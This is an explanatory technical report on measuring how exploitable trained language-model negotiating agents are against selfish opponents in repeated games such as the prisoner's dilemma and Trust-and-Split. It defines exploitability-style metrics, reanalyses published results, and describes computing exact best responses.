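# Testing Whether Trained Language-Model Agents Can Be Exploited by Simple Rational Opponents

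## Background: policies, best responses and social dilemmas

A language-model agent is a language model that acts for someone, for instance by haggling over a price or dividing up a job with other agents. Developers can train such agents to cooperate, and the obvious way to check the training is to let copies of the agent play each other and add up what they earn. In exploitability testing, the tester instead puts the agent opposite an opponent that pursues only its own payoff, and records what each side earns.

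*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) uses a small bargaining game called Trust-and-Split. Two agents share ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each round, both agents get a private hand (rock, paper or scissors). The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each agent sends one message, then both simultaneously state how many coins they want. If the demands total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. The agents do best together if they report their hands truthfully and leave all ten coins to whoever values them more. That agent earns 100 and the other earns nothing, but each holds the winning hand about half the time over many rounds, so each averages about 50 a round.

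Agents that Piche and colleagues trained on the sum of both players' rewards learned almost exactly this, and averaged 49.9 with each other. Agents trained only on their own reward learned to demand everything, and averaged 27.5 with each other. When the two kinds were paired, the cooperative agent averaged 17.5 and the greedy one 50.6. Agents trained by different companies could meet in this way, since protocols already exist for agents from different organisations to talk to each other. A developer who had tested the cooperative agent only with others trained the same way would not have known how poorly it scores against a greedy one.

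The trained cooperators averaged less than 25 against an opponent that always demands ten coins. This is odd, because an agent that tells the truth and never adapts should average 25 by getting half the coins whenever they are worth 10 to it. The cooperators presumably asked for too little even in those rounds. It is also odd that the greedy agents gained so little. They earned only 0.7 more per round than a cooperator earns when paired with another cooperator, while their partners earned 32.4 less.

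### Policies, best responses and the prisoner's dilemma

A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent has seen so far to a probability distribution over its next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is the trained model together with its prompt, so changing the prompt changes the policy even if the weights stay the same.

A *best response* to a policy is whatever behaviour earns the most against it. Write $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the payoff that player $i$ can expect when it plays policy $\pi_i$ and the other player plays $\pi_{-i}$. Then, in the notation of Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021), in *Student of Games*, $\pi_i^b$ is a best response if

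$$u_i(\pi_i^b, \pi_{-i}) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}).$$

A best response is defined against a fixed policy for the other player, so it may do badly against a different policy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

That is a statement about stability, and a stable outcome can be a bad one. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Piche and colleagues use, with the row player's first:

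| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the best response to either move. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, and it gives each player 1, whereas mutual cooperation would give each 3. A *social dilemma* is any game in which, as here, each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so.

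In a *repeated game* the same players meet round after round and remember what happened, which lets a policy reward or punish earlier moves. Three strategies for the repeated (or "iterated") prisoner's dilemma turn up in nearly every test. Always-cooperate and always-defect do what their names suggest. Always-defect is also the simplest *greedy agent*, meaning one that takes as much as it can in every round. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and from then on copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments and won both, as Axelrod recounts in a passage reproduced on the site book excerptise. Over ten rounds, the row strategy earns the following totals:

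| | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| **Always-defect** | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat loses to always-defect 9 to 14, and the entire gap comes from the first round. Always-cooperate loses to always-defect 0 to 50.

If both players know which round is the last, either can defect in it without being punished, because no rounds follow. Against tit-for-tat, an opponent that cooperates nine times and then defects scores 32, compared with 30 for cooperating in all ten rounds. If both players expect defection in the tenth round, they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that this argument fails when there is no known last round. Its example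 of a cooperative equilibrium is the "grim" strategy, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever.

The usual way to remove the last round is to let the game continue after each round with some probability $\delta$. The expected number of rounds is $1/(1-\delta)$, as the online chapter *Repeated Games* explains for a game with the same payoffs. Against a grim opponent, steady cooperation earns $3/(1-\delta)$ in expectation. Defecting from the start earns 5 once and 1 thereafter, for an expected total of $5 + \delta/(1-\delta)$. Cooperation is at least as good when $\delta \geq 1/2$, which means an expected length of at least two rounds. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium for every value of $\delta$. Piche and colleagues trained on matches of fixed length and found no practical difference from matches of random length, so the distinction may matter less for trained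 language models than it does in theory.

### Self-play, cross-play and social welfare

*Self-play* means games between copies of one policy, and *cross-play* means games between different policies. In the ten-round table, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat each score 30 in self-play and 30 against each other. Games among cooperative agents will therefore not distinguish the two policies, but a single match against always-defect will. This is the basic reason for testing with selfish opponents.

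(Researchers also use "self-play" for a way of training, in which the agent learns by playing its own latest version. An agent that learns this way can come to do well against recent versions of itself and poorly against older ones. Piche and colleagues therefore kept a store of earlier versions as sparring partners when they trained their own, more robust agents.)

*Social welfare* is a score for how well all the players do together. It is usually the sum of their payoffs, which Piche and colleagues use, but it can also be the product, known as Nash welfare. The two can rank outcomes differently. When a defector meets a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are 5 and 0, which gives a sum of 5 and a product of 0. Mutual defection gives a sum of 2 and a product of 1. Exploiting a cooperator therefore ranks above mutual defection by the sum but below it by the product. Neither score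 measures how much a selfish newcomer could take from the agents, so testers report both welfare and exploitability.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

Exploitability has an exact definition in two-player zero-sum games, such as two-player poker, where one side's winnings are the other side's losses. Start with what player $i$ could gain by switching to a best response while the other player carries on as before:

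$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

(This $\delta_i$ is unrelated to the continuation probability above; the literature uses the letter for both.) The sum of $\delta_i$ over the players is called NashConv. Exploitability is the mean, so it is half of NashConv in a two-player game. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) follow this convention. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) instead uses "exploitability" for the sum, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two because of the definition alone.

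NashConv, the sum of the $\delta_i$, is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. No $\delta_i$ can be negative, because a player can always keep its current policy and gain nothing. The sum is therefore zero only when every $\delta_i$ is zero, which means each player is already playing a best response, and that is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, two agents that always play rock tie every game. Either could win every game by switching to paper, so NashConv is 2 and exploitability is 1. Two agents that each pick at random with equal odds score 0 on both.

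In zero-sum games, exploitability can also be defined for a single policy. Every such game has a *value*, the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself, and *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines a policy's exploitability as this value minus the policy's worst-case payoff. An equilibrium policy has zero exploitability because it earns at least the game's value against any opponent, a property that *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) calls "unbeatability".

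Testing an agent against a strong opponent is a poor substitute for computing a best response to it. Timbers and colleagues used an ordinary reinforcement-learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature version of the game. The agent lost 0.72 a game to an opponent from a standard equilibrium-finding algorithm, which suggests it was moderately weak. The exact calculation gave a NashConv of 4.78, so a best responder would win about 2.39 a game, averaged over the two seats. An agent that moves at random has a NashConv of 4.74, so by this worst-case measure the trained agent was no better than random.

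Exploitability can still be computed for games in which both sides can gain, but the result has a different meaning. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, notes that the traditional definition covers only two-player zero-sum games. He extends it by taking the largest $\delta_i$ among the players, which is also zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's gain is the tested agent's loss, but in Trust-and-Split the greedy agent was only 0.7 better off than a cooperator among cooperators, while its partner was 32.4 worse off. A single policy can count as an equilibrium policy in a zero-sum game because one player's half of one equilibrium fits with the other player's half of another. This does not hold in general for other games. For example, keeping left is an equilibrium policy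 for a driver when others keep left, but not when they keep right. The most serious problem for this report is that two always-defect agents get a perfect score of zero while earning 1 each instead of 3. Schmid and colleagues call the guarantee of a Nash equilibrium "less meaningful" outside the zero-sum setting, and Piche and colleagues, who tested their agents empirically, write that a worst-case guarantee "is not straightforward to define in general-sum games". There are several alternatives to exploitability, and they measure different things.

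### Computable rational opponents

The tester needs opponents whichever measure they use. "Computable rational opponent" describes the kind needed, but it is not an established term in game theory.

Here, a *rational* opponent pursues its own payoff and gives no weight to anyone else's. It need not do this well. Always-defect is a best response in a single round, but over ten rounds against tit-for-tat it earns 14 when it could have earned 32. An opponent that gives up some of its own payoff to harm others is not rational in this sense, even though it might hurt the tested agent more.

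An opponent is *computable* if the tester can run a procedure that produces its moves. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proved that in a large class of repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a computer program can play have no best response that any program can play. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) describes a more extreme case, found by Fortnow and Whang, in which a strategy is quick to compute but no program ever gets close to optimal play against it. The best that any opponent could do is therefore a different standard from the best that any runnable opponent could do.

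These results concern games that never end. If a match has a fixed length and a fixed set of moves, a computer can in principle work through every possible history, but in practice there may be too many. In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, an opponent has about 350,000 histories to consider, which a computer can search easily. Timbers and colleagues put heads-up limit hold'em, with about $10^{14}$ decision points, at the edge of what is feasible, and no-limit hold'em, with about $10^{160}$, far beyond it. Games in which players exchange free text, such as Trust-and-Split, have too many histories to list.

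A tester can obtain an opponent in three ways. The first is to write a fixed rule, most obviously always-defect. The second, if the game is small enough, is to calculate a best response to the agent. The third is to train an opponent by reinforcement learning. Calculation and training both work because, as Timbers and colleagues state, the game becomes an ordinary single-agent problem for one player once the other player's policy is fixed.

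Piche and colleagues wrote their greedy agents for the prisoner's dilemma by hand. They could not do this for Trust-and-Split, because opponents in that game have to talk, so they trained the greedy agents described in the opening example. Those agents had learned by playing copies of themselves and never practised against the cooperators they later took advantage of. An *exploiter*, an opponent built or trained to profit from one particular policy, might have pushed the cooperators' score below 17.5.

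## Measuring exploitation with fixed opponents

The greedy agents that Piche and colleagues used were *fixed* opponents, meaning they had finished learning before the test began and matches did not change their policies. Fixed opponents take little compute to run, and two testers who use the same ones can compare results. Interpreting the scores is harder, because each match produces one payoff per side, and whether the tested agent looks exploited depends a good deal on which difference the tester calculates.

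### Three measures

Suppose the game is symmetric, so it does not matter which seat an agent takes. Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against policy $\sigma$. Here $\pi$ is the policy under test and $\sigma$ is the fixed opponent.

The *deviation gain* is what the opponent earns by exploiting the policy, minus what it would earn by playing as the policy does:

$$D = u(\sigma, \pi) - u(\pi, \pi).$$

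If $D$ is positive, a player surrounded by copies of $\pi$ would do better by switching to $\sigma$.

The *shortfall* compares the tested agent's payoff with its *security value*, the payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does:

$$S = v - u(\pi, \sigma), \qquad v = \max_{\pi'} \min_{\sigma'} u(\pi', \sigma').$$

If $S$ is positive, the agent did worse than it could have done by playing safe.

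The *payoff gap* is the opponent's payoff minus the tested agent's:

$$G = u(\sigma, \pi) - u(\pi, \sigma).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma the security value is 1 per round. An agent that always defects gets at least 1 in every round, and an opponent that always defects never lets it have more. Dividing the ten-round totals by ten gives these figures per round, with always-defect as the opponent:

| Tested agent | Earns in self-play | Earns against always-defect | Always-defect earns | Deviation gain | Shortfall | Payoff gap |
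|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| **Always-defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 3 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −1.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

All three measures are large and positive for always-cooperate, as they should be. All three are zero for always-defect, just as exploitability is.

The measures give conflicting results for tit-for-tat. Its deviation gain is −1.6, so a player among tit-for-tat agents would lose heavily by switching to always-defect. Its shortfall is only 0.1, because it cooperates once before it has seen its opponent defect. But its payoff gap of 0.5 is worse than the gap for always-defect. Tit-for-tat defects only after its opponent has, so it always finishes a match level or slightly behind. Ranking by the gap alone would put it below always-defect, which seems wrong.

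A little algebra explains the disagreement. Let $L = u(\pi, \pi) - u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the tested agent's loss, meaning how much less it earns against the opponent than against its own copy. Then

$$G = D + L \qquad \text{and} \qquad L = \big(u(\pi, \pi) - v\big) + S.$$

For tit-for-tat, $L$ is 2.1. The lost benefit of mutual cooperation, which always-defect never provides, accounts for 2.0 of this, and tit-for-tat could have kept only the remaining 0.1 by playing safe. A large loss is weak evidence of exploitation because any agent that cooperates well with its own copy will have one against a partner who refuses to cooperate.

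The deviation gain is closely related to exploitability as game theorists define it. In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) applied that definition to a language model, Llama-2-70B, in games including the prisoner's dilemma, Colonel Blotto (in which players divide their forces among several battlefields) and all-pay auctions (in which losing bidders pay too). They asked the model the same question many times and treated the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy. They compared strategies in pairs, because a strategy's payoff depends on the opponent. They also reported exploitability, which does not depend on a choice of opponent. Exploitability here means $\delta_i$, a player's gain from switching to a best response.

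When both players start out using the tested policy, that quantity is the deviation gain with a best response in place of $\sigma$. The deviation gain against any particular opponent is therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and sometimes a loose one. Tit-for-tat's deviation gain is −1.6 against always-defect, but +0.2 against an opponent that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, which earns 3.2 a round. Kempinski and colleagues treat less exploitable strategies as higher quality. That is reasonable in a zero-sum game like Blotto, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it ranks always-defect highest.

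### The two splitting games

Piche and colleagues tested their agents in the prisoner's dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm, a version of Trust-and-Split without messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, they called the moves A and B and left out the game's name, because a language model has probably read a lot about the game and could otherwise recite the textbook answer.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each of ten rounds. Each item is worth either 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents can see all the values. The values are random, subject to two conditions: the agents must disagree about at least one category, and the three values must add up to the same total for both. The agents simultaneously state how much of each category they want. If agent $a$ demands $p_a$ and agent $b$ demands $p_b$ of a category with $q$ items, then $a$ receives

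$$q_a = \frac{q \, p_a}{\max(q,\; p_a + p_b)}.$$

This is the same proportional division as in Trust-and-Split. If one agent demands ten hats and the other five, they get 6.7 and 3.3. Piche and colleagues took the rule from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the training method they adapted. The two sides do not have to agree on anything, so every round produces a payoff that a learning agent can learn from.

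The two agents must have the same number of 10s, arranged differently, so there is always exactly one category that the first agent values more, one that the second values more, and one that they value equally. This makes it possible to calculate what simple policies will earn.

The cooperative policy that Piche and colleagues wrote for this game demands all ten items of a category that it values more, none of a category that the other agent values more, and five when the values are equal. Their greedy policy demands ten of everything. When two cooperators meet, each gets 100 from its favoured category and 5 or 50 from the shared one, depending on whether those items are worth 1 or 10. When two greedy agents meet, each gets half of everything. If both kinds of round are equally common, the averages per round are as follows, with the row player's payoff first:

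| Split No-Comm | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 127.5, 127.5 | 68.3, 141.7 |
| **Greedy** | 141.7, 68.3 | 82.5, 82.5 |

For Trust-and-Split, take a cooperator to be an agent that is honest about its hand, demands ten coins when it holds the winning hand and demands none when it holds the losing one. If each agent holds the winning hand half the time, the averages are:

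| Trust-and-Split | Other cooperates | Other is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Greedy** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Both tables have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. A greedy agent gets a slightly higher payoff whatever the other side does, and mutual greed is much worse than mutual cooperation. But the cooperator's loss is much larger relative to the greedy agent's gain than in the standard version, where a defector gains 2 by betraying a cooperator, who loses 3. In Split No-Comm the greedy agent gains 14.2 and the cooperator loses 59.2. In Trust-and-Split the gain is 2.5 and the loss is 25.

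The tables also give the security value. An agent that demands ten of everything always receives at least half, because the opponent cannot demand more than ten. If the opponent also demands ten of everything, the agent receives at most half. The security value is therefore the payoff when both demand ten of everything, which is 82.5 in Split No-Comm and 27.5 in Trust-and-Split.

### Opponents and matches

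Piche and colleagues wrote the opponents for Split No-Comm by hand, as they did for the prisoner's dilemma. For Trust-and-Split, they used the trained greedy agents and cooperators from the opening example. They were most interested in a third group of agents, trained with Advantage Alignment, which changes the learning update so that an agent learns to reward cooperation and punish greed.

The test is a small tournament in which each type of agent plays its own type and each of the others. For each pairing, the team ran 256 games of ten rounds for each of eight *seeds*, which are complete training runs that differ only in their random numbers. That makes about 20,000 rounds per pairing. The team has since revised the paper, and co-author Juan Duque's page at Mila, a Montreal institute, lists it as accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

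Piche and colleagues report payoffs rather than any of the three measures, but the measures can be calculated from the payoffs by subtraction. They describe a robust agent as one that stops cooperating once it has evidence that the other agent is uncooperative.

### Results for agents trained on the sum of rewards

These are the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split against the greedy agents. The shortfall uses the greedy agents' payoff against each other, 27.5, as a stand-in for the security value. In this game, the security value calculated from the payoff rule is also 27.5, so the substitution doesn't change the shortfall.

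| Tested agents | Earn in self-play | Earn against greedy agents | Greedy agents earn | Deviation gain | Shortfall | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on summed rewards** | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 33.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 | −11.6 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents trained on summed rewards have a deviation gain of 0.7, which is small enough that it might be sampling error. Their payoff gap is 33.1, so they do very badly by that measure even though almost nothing is wrong with them by deviation gain.

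The payoff rule explains how both can be true. When the greedy agent holds the winning hand, a cooperator leaves it all ten coins, worth 100 to it, which is what it would have received by cooperating. When it holds the losing hand, its demand for ten coins gets it five, each worth 1 to it but 10 to the cooperator. The cooperator therefore loses ten times what the greedy agent gains.

This also limits the deviation gain. A player in Trust-and-Split can earn at most every coin in every round, which averages 55. Against agents that earn 50 with each other, the deviation gain cannot exceed 5, even if they give up every coin. A tester who had only this number would find it very hard to distinguish a slightly exploitable agent from a completely exploitable one.

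The shortfall of 10.0 is more informative, because it would have been only 2.5 if the cooperators had earned the 25 that an honest agent gets without adapting. If the greedy agents demanded ten coins in every round and the hands were evenly divided, the cooperators must have received about 3.4 coins per round with the winning hand and about 0.5 with the losing one to produce both averages. An agent gets 3.4 coins against a demand for ten by asking for about five. So against a greedy partner, the cooperators departed from honest cooperation even in the rounds where it meant asking for everything. They had practised only with partners who left them the coins, and perhaps they behaved erratically when a partner did not.

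The same calculation explains why the deviation gain was so small. The greedy agents should have gained 2.5, but the cooperators occasionally kept a coin or two while holding the losing hand. Those coins were worth 10 each to the greedy agents, so losing a few cancelled most of the gain. The mistakes therefore lowered the deviation gain even though they also left the cooperators worse off.

### Results for the Advantage Alignment agents

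The Advantage Alignment agents do much better. A player playing with them would earn 41.6 by behaving as they do and only 30.0 by being greedy, so their deviation gain is −11.6. Against the greedy opponent, they finish 1.3 below their security value and 3.8 behind the opponent. They earn 15.4 less than in self-play, but 14.1 of that loss is the benefit of cooperation, which the greedy opponent did not provide.

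These averages combine training runs that learned different behavior. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight seeds learned to be greedy and earned about what greedy agents earn with each other. If those two averaged 27.5 in self-play, the other six must have averaged 46.3 to produce the reported 41.6. Suppose also that the two greedy runs tied 27.5 to 27.5 with the greedy opponents. Then the six cooperative runs earned about 25.8 against opponents who earned 30.8, which gives them a deviation gain of −15.5, a shortfall of 1.7 and a payoff gap of 5.1. Including the failed runs made the method look less cooperative and slightly safer than its successful runs are. It would be better to report the measures for each seed.

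The other games had failed runs too. One seed was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. In Split No-Comm, two seeds stayed at the payoff for mutual greed and a third drifted slightly below the maximum. In an earlier version of the paper, the agents' payoff in Split No-Comm was about 86% of the full-cooperation payoff. With two greedy seeds and six perfect ones it would be 91%, so the two greedy seeds account for about 9 of the missing 14 points.

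One way to judge whether a shortfall of 1.3 is good is to compare it with a simple rule. Piche and colleagues included baselines in which ordinary language models were prompted to play tit-for-tat. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma needs only a couple of sentences. The one for Trust-and-Split also has to define cooperation as being honest about your hand, then demanding ten coins with the winning hand and none with the losing one. It instructs the model to cooperate first, and afterwards to defect whenever the other agent lied or defected in the previous round. Prompted baselines are worth including in any test of this kind because they take very little effort to set up and can show whether training was needed to make the agent as robust as it is.

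An agent that followed that prompt to the letter would play tit-for-tat and forgive a greedy opponent after about half the rounds. In Trust-and-Split, a greedy agent with the winning hand demands ten coins, as a cooperator would, so its greed is visible only when it holds the losing hand, which happens in about half the rounds. We can calculate that over ten rounds the tit-for-tat player would cooperate in about 5.5 and earn 26.1 a round, while the greedy agent would earn 41.3. The Advantage Alignment agents earned almost the same as the tit-for-tat player, 26.2, but their greedy opponents earned only 30.0.

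So the trained agents must be less forgiving than strict tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperated in the first round and was greedy in every later round would hold a greedy opponent to 30.0, the figure in the table. Piche and colleagues do show an example of tit-for-tat behaviour. One agent demands ten coins with a losing hand, its Advantage Alignment partner does the same in the next round, and the partner goes back to demanding none after the first agent has backed down. Perhaps the agents forgive only after a clear concession, and the absence of a visible offence is not enough. That would be a sensible policy for this game. The opponent's payoff revealed it, but a shortfall computed against always-greedy opponents would not have.

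(Split No-Comm does not have this problem. Every round includes a category that the other agent values more, so a demand for ten of everything is always visibly greedy. Strict tit-for-tat loses only the first round, and would finish 1.4 below its security value.)

Piche and colleagues also found that their agents partly exploit unconditional cooperators. At least some of this is expected from the two greedy seeds, which had no reason to treat a cooperator any better than they treated each other. None of the three measures reflects this exploitation, because they all measure how the tested agent fares against a greedy opponent. To detect it, a tester has to put a cooperator in the pool and look for a negative payoff gap, which means that the tested agent is exploiting the cooperator.

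### Choosing the opponent pool

Always-defect belongs in every *opponent pool*, the finite set of opponents used to test a policy. It is not enough by itself, because many quite different policies behave identically against it. The ten-round prisoner's dilemma totals below are for three cooperative policies against three fixed opponents, with the tested agent's total first.

| Tested agent | Against always-defect | Against an opponent that defects only in round ten | Against an opponent that defects only in round five |
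|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 0, 50 | 27, 32 | 27, 32 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 9, 14 | 27, 32 | 29, 29 |
| **Grim** | 9, 14 | 27, 32 | 37, 17 |

Tit-for-tat and the grim strategy get the same result against always-defect, because the opponent never cooperates, so neither strategy returns to cooperation. Their results differ against an opponent that defects once in the middle of the match. Tit-for-tat defects once in return and the match ends level, while grim defects for five rounds and finishes 20 points ahead.

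The earlier version of the paper by Piche and colleagues described the agents' strategy in Split No-Comm as similar to grim, and the revised version describes it as tit-for-tat. Both descriptions are based on sample matches. Scores against the always-greedy opponent can't show which is right, but adding an opponent that is greedy only once to the pool could.

The opponent that defects only in round ten is the only one that gains against all three policies, by 0.2 per round each time. A tester should therefore report the largest deviation gain in the pool along with the average. Tit-for-tat's average over these three opponents is −0.5, from which a reader could easily conclude that no opponent can gain by exploiting it. The average also depends on how many harmless opponents the tester included.

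Games with messages need opponents that differ in what they say as well as in what they demand. The earlier version of the paper reports that greedy agents in Trust-and-Split told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins. If the greedy opponents in the tournament behaved the same way, the tournament tested whether agents could resist open greed but hardly tested whether they could detect lies. An opponent that always claims to have the winning hand would be easy to add. Once the tester can't think of more tricks to script, it makes more sense to train an opponent to find new ones.

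### Choosing the baseline

The deviation gain uses the tested policy's self-play payoff as its baseline, so it can mislead if the policy plays badly against itself. For example, a suspicious version of tit-for-tat defects in the first round and copies the other player's previous move afterwards. Two copies defect against each other for the whole match and earn 1 a round each. An opponent that always cooperates loses the first round, after which both sides cooperate, and it earns 2.7 a round. The deviation gain is 1.7, nearly as high as when the tested policy always cooperates. But the opponent has not exploited the suspicious agent, which earns 3.2 a round, far above its security value of 1. A positive deviation gain is a sign of exploitation only if the tested agent is also worse off.

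One remedy is to use the payoff from full cooperation as the baseline instead. For Trust-and-Split that is 50, which would change the Advantage Alignment agents' figure from −11.6 to −20. This baseline is the same for every agent, which makes comparisons easier. But the resulting figure no longer measures whether a player among these agents would profit by switching, since that player would give up 41.6 rather than 50. Testers who want to compare several policies could reasonably report both figures.

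The security value can also be hard to compute. In the prisoner's dilemma and both splitting games, it equals the mutual-greed payoff, because greed is both the safest thing an agent can do and the most damaging thing an opponent can do. This doesn't hold in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. The greedy choice is to keep going, and if both drivers are greedy they crash. A driver can guarantee something much better than a crash by swerving. If the mutual-greed payoff were used as the security value, an agent could crash in every match and still have a shortfall of zero.

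### Which measure to use

A developer who is about to deploy an agent among strangers should care most about the shortfall, which is the part of the loss that the agent could have avoided without any help from the other side. The rest of the loss depends on whether the stranger was ever willing to cooperate.

The deviation gain matters more to someone responsible for a whole population of agents, such as a marketplace operator. If it is negative for every opponent people are likely to bring, greedy newcomers will earn less than the agents already there, and the newcomers' owners will have a reason to change them. If it is positive, more owners are likely to use greedy agents.

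The payoff gap is the right measure when relative standing matters, for instance when the two agents act for firms competing for the same customers. In other settings, it is mostly useful for identifying results to investigate. A gap of 33.1 warrants a closer look, but the gap alone does not show whether the opponent gained a lot or the tested agent needlessly lowered its own payoff.

The cooperators' deviation gain of 0.7 offers little reassurance. It means that an opponent has little to gain by choosing greed over cooperation. But the greedy agents in this experiment never made that choice, because they were already greedy when they first met a cooperator.

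## Calculating the best response exactly

In a small enough game, a tester can calculate an opponent that makes that choice as well as any opponent could. Unlike a scripted opponent, it does not require the tester to think of the trick beforehand.

### Working backwards from the last round

Suppose the game is the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and call the record of both players' moves so far a *history*. The tester then does the following:

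1. List every history that could occur, from the empty one before round one to every possible record of nine rounds.
2. Show the model each history, in the same prompt and format as in a real match, and estimate how likely it is to cooperate next.
3. For each nine-round history, work out which final move would earn the opponent more on average, given the model's probabilities.
4. Do the same for the eight-round histories, adding to each move's immediate payoff the best total that the opponent can expect afterwards. Continue back to the empty history.

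Game theorists call this *backward induction*. In symbols, let $P(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the model plays $a$ after history $h$, and let $u(b, a)$ be the opponent's payoff in one round when it plays $b$. The most that the opponent can expect from $h$ onwards is

$$V(h) = \max_b \sum_a P(a \mid h)\,\big[u(b, a) + V(h, a, b)\big],$$

with $V = 0$ once the match is over. The value at the empty history is the best response's total. The same probabilities also give the model's payoff against its own copy, and the difference between the two is its exploitability.

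Tit-for-tat is a good worked example because its next move depends only on the opponent's last move, so the opponent has just two situations to consider. Each entry below is the opponent's total from that point on if it makes the given move now and plays optimally afterwards.

| Rounds left | Tit-for-tat will cooperate: opponent cooperates | Tit-for-tat will cooperate: opponent defects | Tit-for-tat will defect: opponent cooperates | Tit-for-tat will defect: opponent defects |
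|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **2** | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **3** | 11 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| **10** | 32 | 31 | 29 | 27 |

If tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting is better with one round left, 5 points to 3, and cooperating is better with more rounds left, though usually by only one point. The best response therefore cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, scoring 32 against 30 for cooperating throughout. The pool in the previous section included this opponent, but testing a pool could not have shown that no other opponent scores higher. The table shows that an opponent can defect in the first round and still score 31 if it cooperates from the second round through the ninth and defects in the tenth.

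A language model may react to anything in the history, so the tester cannot assume that two situations cover everything. Each round has four possible outcomes, which gives $1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 4^9 = 349{,}525$ decision points. Twenty queries at each would take about seven million queries. Richer games have far more decision points. In Split No-Comm, if demands are whole numbers from 0 to 10, each side has 1,331 possible demands, so the first round alone has about 1.8 million outcomes. For games like that, or games with free text, testers need the learned approximations described in the next section.

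### The error in each shortcut

The calculation is exact only for the policy it is given. *NashDreamer* (2026) used this kind of calculation on a game-playing neural network, extracting the policy by querying the network at every decision point. That extraction was the only approximation, but with a language model it causes most of the problems.

One way to extract the probabilities is to read the scores the model assigns to each possible next word. In *Teaching AI Agent to Play Poker Strategically Through Preference Optimization*, Polasa, Kraiduang and colleagues (2026) did this for small models playing poker, using the scores for "fold", "call" and "raise". This method needs one query per decision point, but it only works for a model that answers immediately. If the deployed agent reasons before it moves, its move depends on that reasoning, and forcing an immediate answer tests a different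 policy.

The alternative is to ask the model repeatedly and count its answers. Sampling noise in the counts makes the model look more exploitable than it is, because the best response is chosen to maximize the gain against those counts, including any imbalance that arose by chance. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses one if they differ. A model that chooses each side with probability one half cannot be exploited. But if a tester asks it 20 times and calculates the best response to the observed frequencies, the apparent gain averages 0.18 points a game. With 1,000 queries it is still about 0.025.

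A tester could also set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. If the model then always gives the same answer to the same history, only the opponent's moves vary, and 1,023 histories are enough for ten rounds. But again, the tested policy differs from the one in use unless the agent will also run at temperature zero there.

Shortening the match to five rounds leaves 341 decision points. It also doubles the weight of the last round, so tit-for-tat loses 0.4 a round to its best response instead of 0.2. A short match can also end before an agent's defences appear. For example, an agent that tolerates two defections and defects forever after the third is indistinguishable from always-cooperate in a three-round match.

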